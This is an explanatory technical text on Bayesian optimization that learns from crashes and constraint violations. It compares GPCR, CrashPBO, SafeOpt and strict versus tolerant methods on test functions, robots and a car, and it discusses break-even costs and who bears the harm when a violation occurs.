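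A classifier also discards useful measurements. Suppose two trials on the cooling machine succeed, one 20 K below the cut-out temperature and the other only 1 K below. A classifier records both as successes, although the second nearly triggered the cut-out.

### One model for readings and crashes

Marco and colleagues designed a model that keeps this warning. Their Gaussian process for classified regression, or GPCR, fits a single function to the constraint g, using readings from trials that succeed and only the fact of failure from trials that crash. In this model, a trial succeeds when g(x) ≤ c, where the threshold c is estimated instead of set to zero.

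The model connects g to the data through a likelihood, which gives the plausibility of an observation for each possible value of g:

- Success with reading y: 1{g ≤ c} × N(y; g, τ²)
- Crash: 1{g ≥ c}

N(y; g, τ²) is the density at y of a normal distribution with mean g and standard deviation τ. After a success, g is probably close to the reading and cannot exceed the threshold. After a crash, every value of g above the threshold is equally consistent with the observation, and the Gaussian process prior determines which are more likely, so the operator does not have to assign a value to the failure.

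The model multiplies the prior for g at all tested settings by these likelihoods. The result is a normal distribution with parts cut off at c, which has no convenient formula, so Marco and colleagues approximate it with an ordinary normal distribution. They use expectation propagation, which repeatedly adjusts the mean and covariance of the ordinary distribution until they approximately match those of the truncated one.

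Let m and S be the resulting mean and covariance at the tested settings. The model then predicts g at a new setting x with

μ_g(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ m

σ_g²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (I − SK⁻¹) k(x)

where K and k(x) are the prior covariances from the usual Gaussian process. The chance that a trial at x succeeds is

Φ((c − μ_g(x))/σ_g(x))

Marco and colleagues use this probability in constrained expected improvement. Until a trial succeeds, the search runs the setting most likely to succeed, regardless of the objective.

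The approximation does not rule out a setting that has crashed. In the one-control example, with a single crash and c fixed at 0, the approximate distribution has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60, so the formula gives the crashed setting a 9% chance of success. The objective model also has no reading at that setting, so the expected gain there may remain high, and the search can repeat the crash if nothing else looks nearly as promising.

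The sharp cutoff causes a different problem when crashes are partly random. If the same setting succeeds one day and crashes the next, g would have to be both at most c and at least c, so it would have to equal c, even if the successful reading was far below the threshold. Stenger and colleagues state the problem in terms of a minimum probability of success, which allows for such mixed outcomes.

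### Learning the threshold

GPCR estimates the threshold together with θ, the kernel's lengthscale and variance. It chooses the values that maximize

log Z(c, θ) + log p(c) + log p(θ), subject to c > y_max

Z is the approximate probability of all the observations, p(c) and p(θ) are priors, and y_max is the highest constraint reading from any successful trial. The threshold c must be higher than y_max because the system did not crash at that reading. The prior for c is a gamma distribution over c − y_max.

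Crashes pull the estimated threshold down toward y_max. Suppose a robot's successful trials have used up to 104 amperes, and a trial then crashes at a setting where the model predicted 100 amperes with a standard deviation of 10. The probability of this crash was 31% if the threshold is 105 amperes, but only 2.3% if it is 120 amperes. The crash was therefore about 14 times as likely under the lower threshold, which is evidence for that threshold over the higher one.

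With few crashes, the prior strongly influences how far above y_max the estimate lies. The method also assumes that the measured quantity causes the failure. If the cooling machine cuts out because of high pressure and the model contains only temperature, the method will estimate a temperature threshold that does not exist.

### Tests with two, six and ten controls

Marco and colleagues compared GPCR with six other approaches on standard test functions. The constraint was

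g(x) = sin(2πx₁) × … × sin(2πx_d) ≤ 0

for d controls between 0 and 1. It divides the search range into 2^d boxes, half of them safe and half unsafe. Each method started from a random safe setting and ran 100 trials, and they repeated every test 100 times. The table gives the average percentage of safe trials.

| Method | 2 controls | 6 controls | 10 controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed high penalty | 70.0 | 64.5 | 53.0 |
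| First reading as penalty | 70.4 | 63.5 | 50.5 |
| Worst reading so far as penalty | 69.2 | 64.2 | 51.4 |
| GPCR | 79.4 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| PIBU, a classifier with local search | 96.1 | 80.9 | 86.1 |
| Constrained expected improvement | 75.1 | 48.1 | 92.9 |
| SafeOpt | 100 | Not computed | Not computed |

Half of the range is safe, so random picks would be safe 50% of the time. With ten controls, the three penalty methods barely exceeded 50%, so they learned almost nothing about where crashes occur. GPCR had a higher share of safe trials than all three on every function, and lower average regret.

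SafeOpt made no unsafe trials with two controls, but it never left its first safe region. It scales poorly with the number of controls, so Marco and colleagues could not compute its results for the other two functions. PIBU also stayed near its starting point. It crashed less often than GPCR on every function, but had higher regret with two and six controls because it missed better safe regions elsewhere. A high share of safe trials can therefore mean that a search took too few risks to find a good setting.

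Unlike GPCR, constrained expected improvement was given the true threshold and the value of g even after a failure. It had lower regret than GPCR with two and ten controls. With six controls, GPCR had the lowest regret of all the methods, and constrained expected improvement had more unsafe trials than random picks would have. Missing measurements alone therefore cannot explain the differences between the two methods.

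GPCR estimated the threshold with an error of about 5% of the range from −1 to 1. Its estimates were on average slightly above the true value of 0, which Marco and colleagues attribute to the prior.

### A jumping robot

Marco and colleagues then used GPCR to teach Solo, a lightweight four-legged robot, to jump as high as possible. They tuned four gains, numbers that determine how strongly the knee and hip motors correct errors in position and speed. The objective f was the negative of the jump's greatest height. The constraint g was the sum of the peak currents in the robot's eight motors.

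High jumps need high currents, but too much current makes the supply voltage drop. The control boards then shut down all the motors, and the robot crashes on landing. Nobody knew the exact threshold beforehand, and a failed jump gave no measurement of height or current.

The search ran 50 trials, starting from a corner of the permitted range. Many of the high jumps between trials 12 and 34 came from settings close to ones that caused crashes, and ten failures occurred in one area with high gains. After trial 34 the search moved to safer settings, where the jumps were generally lower.

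The best setting came at trial 26. In ten repeat jumps, it reached an average height of 0.784 m and used 104.48 amperes. The highest jump that an earlier study had achieved on the same robot, after much manual tuning, was 0.65 m. Marco and colleagues report an improvement of 34%. This figure counts only the height gained above the robot's resting position of 0.25 m:

(0.784 − 0.65)/(0.65 − 0.25) = 0.134/0.40 ≈ 34%

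Relative to the full height of 0.65 m, the improvement is about 21%. Either way, the robot jumped about 13 cm higher.

GPCR estimated the current threshold at 112.34 amperes, about 8 amperes above the average for the best jump. Marco and colleagues suggest using this value in future safety mechanisms for the robot. The estimate comes from a single run and no independent measurement confirmed it, so an operator should keep the current below it by some margin.

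A margin set in advance can exclude good solutions. In the experiment, the best jump was close to the failures, and a threshold set too low by hand could have ruled it out. The experiment doesn't show how much GPCR contributed, because no other automatic method ran on the robot.

### Crashes reported by a person

Some goals are hard to measure at all. A person can often say which of two robot movements looks better, but not give either a reliable score. Preferential Bayesian optimization learns from such comparisons. If lower values of f are better, the model gives the probability that a person prefers setting A to setting B as

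Φ((f(B) − f(A))/(√2τ))

where τ is the standard deviation of the noise in each judgment. The search never observes f itself, but it can estimate which values would explain the choices.

*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) extends this approach with a method called CrashPBO. When the person reports a crash, the algorithm adds virtual comparisons in which the crashed setting loses to every successful one. After 16 successes and 4 crashes, for example, it has 64 such comparisons. The method needs no penalty value because the model uses only the order of the outcomes. At least one of the first two trials must succeed so that there is something to compare with.

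A crash here can be any result that the person firmly rejects, as long as the system can recover from it. The method therefore works even when nobody can define the constraint, but its crash counts include trials in which nothing physically failed.

Menn and colleagues tested CrashPBO on artificial functions with one to eight controls, where about half of each search range was a crash region. Each run had ten trials per control. Crash feedback cut the share of trials that crashed from 30% to 11%, a 63% reduction, when each new trial was compared with the best one so far. The reduction was 50% when each trial was compared with the previous one, and 33% when both settings in a comparison were new. Average performance rose slightly in all three cases.

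SafeOpt had few crashes when its model was correct, but it found no better settings than random search. On the standard test functions, where its model was only approximate, it had slightly more crashes than CrashPBO. SafeOpt's result depended on kernel parameters that Menn and colleagues had to choose by rule of thumb, so the comparison is not a general ranking of the two methods.

They also tested the method on three machines. In the first test, three people each used 15 trials to tune the timing of a quadcopter's backflip, and each ended up preferring a different style. Each person had two or three crashes. A typical crashed trial took 75 seconds because of the reset, while a successful one took 25. If the crash rates from the artificial functions applied here, the average time per trial would fall from 40 seconds to about 30.

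In the second test, a motor had to swing a pendulum upright. The table gives the number of failed attempts in 20 trials.

| Setup | CrashPBO | Same method without crash feedback | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added weight | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 5-gram weight | 6 | 8 | 12 |

The differences are in an encouraging direction, but each case had only one run, and differences this size could easily be due to chance. In the third test, a person tuned the steering of a balancing one-wheeled robot and reported four crashes in 20 trials on a figure-eight course and three in 20 on a ramp. The three crashes reported on the ramp were complaints that the robot turned too slowly.

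### Learning from crashes and limiting them

None of these methods sets a maximum number of crashes. They make crashes less likely by lowering the score of settings that resemble past failures, but a large enough expected gain can outweigh this penalty. Menn and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee safety. In the benchmarks of Marco and colleagues, GPCR had 21 to 31 unsafe trials per 100.

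Crashes may continue even when the model is accurate. If the best setting lies next to the failure region, as it probably did for the jumping robot, testing near the boundary remains useful. The artificial system tuned by Chakrabarty and colleagues did stop failing, but only after hundreds of trials.

An operator who needs a limit on violations can combine a crash model with some of the earlier rules. A crash does not reveal how far the constraint was exceeded, so the operator can't use VABO's squared cost or calculate cumulative violation. A failure budget can still be used because it requires only the number of crashes. For example, XsF could use probabilities of safety from GPCR, though it would still have no proven limit on failures.

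SAFE-BOCP could hold the share of crashes to a target even if the crash model is wrong, because it is usually clear whether a trial crashed. But it needs a starting setting that never crashes, which may be hard to find when the same setting can produce different outcomes. In the pendulum test of Menn and colleagues, the same starting setting failed in one run and succeeded in another.

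## When is it reasonable to accept unsafe trials?

Every method that tolerates violations requires the operator to judge how bad a violation would be before the first trial. The papers on these methods mostly explain this judgment through examples. Xu and colleagues accept slight, brief overheating of a compressor but not violations likely to cause irreversible damage. Marco and colleagues compare a tolerable failure to a child's falls while learning to ride a bicycle, which usually do little harm and teach the child what to avoid.

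In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler and colleagues consider strict methods a poor choice when a crash would leave the robot intact. Such a crash is only an unsuccessful experiment, and accepting a few allows a more aggressive search that can find a better controller. They recommend strict methods where a crash could destroy the robot or a violation would harm a patient.

### Conditions for tolerance

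These examples suggest that violations are tolerable when the harm is small and reversible, the operator can detect it quickly, an independent mechanism can stop the trial, and the system can run again afterward.

A compressor that overheats briefly can cool down again. A broken drill bit must be replaced, but a new one restores the machine at a price the operator knows in advance. An injury to a person may be permanent, and no replacement can undo it.

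Quick detection matters because harm often grows with time. If a compressor overheats at the start of a three-minute trial and nobody checks the temperature until the end, it runs hot for three minutes, whereas an alarm could stop it after ten seconds. Slow damage, such as worn oil that shows up only months later, is harder to manage because the trials that caused it will already have been recorded as safe.

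*Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) recommends physical interlocks, emergency shutdown conditions or model-based safety filters for safety-critical machines, even when the search is strict. An interlock is a device that blocks dangerous operation, for example by cutting the power above a fixed temperature. It protects best when it doesn't share a sensor or model with the search. Suppose 1% of trials are dangerous and the interlock fails 1% of the time. If the interlock's failures are independent of whether a trial is dangerous, one trial in 10,000 causes harm. If the search and the interlock both rely on the same faulty sensor, as many as one trial in 100 could cause harm.

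The stop must also leave the system in a safe state. Switching off a compressor does this, but the jumping quadruped fell because its control boards shut down the motors.

Finally, the operator must be able to continue after a violation. A robot that falls may take a minute to reset, but if it is destroyed, the run ends and any gains from later trials are lost.

### A break-even calculation

A calculation shows how much a failure may cost before a risky trial stops being worthwhile. Suppose a search has 50 trials left and a safe setting to return to. It could jump to a distant, untested region that has a 30% chance of being safe and saving $0.20 per trial compared with the best known setting. Otherwise the jump fails at a cost of C dollars, and the search goes back to the known setting.

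A successful jump saves 0.2 × 50 = $10, so the expected gain is 0.3 × 10 = $3. The expected loss is 0.7 × C. The jump therefore pays only if

C < 3/0.7 ≈ $4.30

In general, with a chance p of success, a saving of s per trial and n trials left, the condition is

C < psn/(1 − p)

The number of trials matters as much as the saving. With only ten trials left, the break-even cost falls to about $0.86. If the operator will use the setting for another 5,000 runs after the search, it rises to more than $430. Risking damage to a $100 part would then be worthwhile, though not in a 50-trial experiment.

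XsF accepts more risk when it still has allowed failures left near the end of a run. That makes sense if the final setting will stay in use for a long time. If the savings end with the last trial, a risky trial can save much more early in the run than late.

The calculation treats every unsuccessful jump as a violation, but the far region may be safe without being any better. Suppose the chances are 30% for safe and better, 30% for safe but no better, and 40% for unsafe. The expected gain is still $3, but the break-even cost rises to 3/0.4 = $7.50.

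### If the probability is wrong

Now suppose a failure costs $4, so the jump looks barely worthwhile at a 30% chance of success. The table shows the expected result if the true chance is different.

| True chance of success | Break-even cost | Expected result if a failure costs $4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10.00 | +$3.00 |
| 30% | $4.30 | +$0.20 |
| 20% | $2.50 | −$1.20 |
| 10% | $1.10 | −$2.60 |

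The jump is no longer worthwhile once the chance falls below 4/14, or about 28.6%, so an error of two percentage points in estimating it is enough to reverse the decision.

The operator can rarely know the chance that precisely for a distant region, because the model's prediction there is almost entirely its prior. With a prior standard deviation of 5 K, a 30% chance of safety corresponds to a prior mean 2.6 K over the limit. Moving that mean to the limit raises the chance to 50%, and moving it to 5 K over the limit lowers the chance to 16%. If every safe outcome brings the saving, the break-even cost rises to $10 in the first case and falls to $1.90 in the second.

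Uncertainty about the chance does not by itself change the answer for a single jump. If the true figure is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, the expected result is the same as for a known chance of 30%. A systematically optimistic estimate does change the answer, and the error repeats if the operator uses the same prior on many machines.

The optimistic rules described earlier omit this comparison. With β = 2, such a rule can permit a trial with only a 2.3% chance of being safe. In the example, that trial would be worthwhile only if a failure cost less than about $0.23.

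*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) defends an optimistic rule on the ground that engineers often restrict the search range beforehand, so that a fair share of settings would be safe even if picked at random. It also links β to the minimum chance of safety α that the operator requires in each trial:

Φ(β) ≤ 1 − α

For α = 30%, β can be at most 0.52. If the operator requires an α above 50%, no optimistic bound meets the condition and the method switches to a conservative one. A well-chosen range makes violations less frequent but doesn't make any single violation less harmful. The defense is therefore persuasive for a robot that can fall without damage and much weaker for one that could injure a bystander.

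### If the cost has no clear limit

The operator may also misjudge the cost of a failure. Suppose a failure usually costs $1 but occasionally destroys a machine worth $1,000. The average cost stays below $4.30 only if fewer than about 0.33% of failures destroy the machine. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 900 failures in a row without such a loss. A search that allows only ten failures cannot provide that evidence, so the operator has to rely on engineering knowledge or a protective device.

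If a failure ends the run, the operator also loses the remaining trials. Suppose the machine does useful work during the search, worth $1 per trial even at the known setting. Losing the other 49 trials then costs $49, which is more than eleven times the break-even cost, without counting the damage to the machine.

Some kinds of harm may have no meaningful average cost. For example, if the chance that a failure costs more than s dollars is 1/s for every s above 1, half of all failures cost less than $2, but one in 100 costs more than $100 and one in a million more than $1 million. The average is infinite because including rarer, more expensive failures keeps raising it without limit. A trial that might fail would then not be worthwhile, however likely it was to succeed.

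An upper limit on the cost changes this. If a reliable stop mechanism ensures that no failure costs more than M dollars, the average is

1 + ln M

With M = $25, this is about $4.20, just below the break-even cost. The stop therefore makes this otherwise unreasonable jump barely reasonable, without changing the search or its model.

Strict methods can still violate constraints, because they certify safety only with high probability. Suppose a strict search could save $10 but has a 5% chance of at least one violation, and each violation costs $1,000. The expected loss is at least $50, far more than the possible saving. If a violation could kill someone, a theorem that guarantees a small failure probability is not enough protection. The operator has to exclude the dangerous settings beforehand or use a barrier that works even when the model is wrong.

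### Are strict methods safer in practice?

A strict method's safety guarantee depends on confidence bounds that operators rarely calculate. Most set β to 2 or 3 instead, so the guarantee may not hold even when serious harm makes a strict method seem the obvious choice. Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, say that, as far as they know, every application has used a rule of thumb rather than the norm bound that the theory requires.

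To test how much this matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 data sets from each, with 100 noisy readings per set. They fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel and lengthscale to each data set and checked whether the true function stayed within two standard deviations of the mean everywhere. On average, it left these bounds in 2,727 of each function's 10,000 data sets. According to their description, the readings came from only a quarter of the range they checked, so part of the test covered areas without data.

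The standard deviation of that figure was 3,882, which is larger than the average. The bounds must therefore have held almost always for many functions and failed most of the time for others. An operator who sets β to 2 doesn't know which kind of function the machine has. A valid β for these functions would have been at least 10 by the theorem's formula.

In a second test, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function with β = 2, starting from random safe settings. SafeOpt made at least one unsafe trial in 2,862 runs, or about 29%. Conditions were fairly favorable in that the kernel was again correct and the Lipschitz constant was slightly larger than necessary. However, the test was demanding because the safety limit was close to the function's average value and much of the range was unsafe. The result counts runs with any violation, so it doesn't measure how large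 or frequent the violations were within a run.

An operator can't solve the problem by adjusting β during the first few trials, because those trials already have to be safe. Fiedler and colleagues propose calculating β from the settings actually tried, which can give narrower bounds than the usual worst-case formula, but the calculation still requires the norm of the unknown function.

Violations also occur on hardware. Stenger and colleagues cite a 2019 study on autonomous racing in which wrong settings for the Gaussian process led to safety violations. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* reports that its violations occurred mainly while the search tested the edge of the safe region to enlarge it. Wider confidence bounds, a more cautious lengthscale or a stricter limit can reduce such violations, but the search then usually needs more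 trials. The operator of a strict search therefore also trades safety against speed, but without a stated limit on violations.

### Noise and rates of change

The bounds can fail even if β and the kernel are right. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) points out that most strict methods assume the same limit on the spread of measurement noise at every setting. It proposes a SafeOpt-like method that users can adapt to other kinds of noise.

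The noise assumption can matter a great deal near a limit. Suppose the temperature model's prior for a setting has its mean at the limit and a standard deviation of 5 K, and a sensor then reads 0.5 K under the limit. If the model assumes noise of 0.2 K, it calculates a 0.6% chance that the setting is unsafe, and the setting passes the strict test with β = 2. If the noise at that setting is really 0.8 K, the chance is about 27%.

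Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues avoid the norm bound by basing safety on two quantities that engineers can interpret more easily: a Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which g can change, and a maximum measurement error E. After a reading y at a safe setting x, their method certifies another setting x′ if

y + E + L·d(x, x′) ≤ 0

If both values are correct, the certified setting is always safe, not just with high probability, because the true constraint value is at most y + E at x and can rise by at most L·d between x and x′. With several constraints, a setting must pass the test for each one. The Gaussian process still helps in choosing among certified settings, but certification no longer depends on it.

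Suppose the compressor's temperature changes by at most 0.1 K per rpm of fan speed and the sensor error is at most 0.5 K. A reading 4 K under the limit then means that speeds up to 35 rpm away are safe. But if the temperature can actually change by 0.2 K per rpm, a speed 35 rpm away could be as much as 3.5 K over the limit. The guarantee therefore depends on not underestimating L. Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues suggest estimating L from simulations or a sensitivity analysis, which measures how strongly the output responds to each control. Estimating it on the real machine would require trials already known to be safe.

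They used the method to tune the steering controller of a self-driving car. Each trial was one lap of a test track. In simulation, the method performed about as well as SafeOpt for several constraints. On the real car, it improved the initial controller, and the car never left the track or broke another safety constraint. These results are encouraging, but a test of one controller on one car can't show how often an engineer's estimate of L will be too low.

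### Caution without a guarantee

As Stenger and colleagues note, a strict rule can still encourage caution after its guarantee has failed. Suppose the model predicts the mean correctly, but its standard deviations are half what they should be. The table shows the risk, in that case, of a trial that only just passes each test.

| Test | Risk according to the model | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, β = 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
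| At least a 90% chance of safety | 10% | 26.1% |
| At least a 50% chance of safety | 50% | 50% |

The strict test permits the least risk, even though it underestimates that risk by the largest factor. The underestimate is dangerous because an operator who trusts the 2.3% may decide that an interlock is unnecessary.

The failures of strict methods don't show that tolerant methods are more reliable, because most tolerant methods use the same Gaussian process. A wrong lengthscale or noise level can also make VABO or XsF exceed its limit. The violation-rate limit of Zhang and colleagues is an exception because it depends on a safe fallback and reliable reports instead of the model.

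The main advantage of a tolerant method is that the operator must decide in advance how much violation is acceptable. That decision can also guide the choice of interlock, the number of spare parts and when to stop the search. A strict method with an arbitrary β also carries some risk, but the operator has no reliable estimate of it.

### What researchers use on hardware

More than half of the 110 hardware studies reviewed by Stenger and colleagues, all from 2025 or earlier, used ordinary Bayesian optimization without any extension for safety, constraints or crashes.

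| Approach | Studies | Share of 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 57 | 52% |
| Strict safety | 16 | 15% |
| Unknown constraints, with violations allowed during the search | 10 | 9% |
| Crash constraints | 5 | 5% |

The table omits other extensions, such as searches with several objectives. Some studies belong to more than one category. Three appear under both unknown constraints and crash constraints, so those two categories contain 12 separate studies, compared with 16 that used strict safety. The climbing robot is the only hardware example of a failure budget named in the review.

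The figure of five understates how many researchers dealt with crashes. At least three studies in the ordinary category also handled failed trials, either by assigning a fixed penalty or by using data from before the crash.

Researchers who used ordinary search may still have considered safety. Stenger and colleagues define it as a search within a range already known to be feasible, so an engineer can exclude dangerous settings before the first trial. The medical category includes exoskeletons, prostheses and robots that assist patients, yet none of its 17 studies used a strict safe search and only one, on a robotic knee, modeled unknown constraints, perhaps because the researchers had already excluded dangerous settings. By contrast, 5 of 11 studies in industrial and process control used a strict safe search.

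These figures count the methods researchers chose and don't measure how many violations occurred or how much harm they did. The review mostly covers leading journals and conferences in control and robotics, so it provides little evidence about fields such as drug testing or materials research. It also finds that the available methods are more advanced than those used outside laboratory demonstrations. The small number of tolerant searches could therefore reflect slow adoption as much as a judgment that violations are unacceptable.

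### Who sets the limit and who bears the harm

In the published examples, the person who designs or runs the search usually sets the limit. Xu and colleagues leave the cost function and the violation budget to the designer, whose bad choices would damage expensive equipment.

In the blood-pressure example of Avery and colleagues, the person running the clinical trial chooses both the 1% violation rate and how much worse a patient may do than on the standard treatment. The patients bear the harm when the constraint is violated. The rate is above zero because nobody can ensure that this will never happen.

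The break-even calculation subtracts losses from gains, which makes sense when one company pays for both the compressor's wear and its electricity. It doesn't carry over easily to a drug trial, where later patients may gain from the search's results but the patient who received the worse treatment gets nothing in return. Avery and colleagues describe the comparison with standard treatment as only one of many safety constraints in such a trial.
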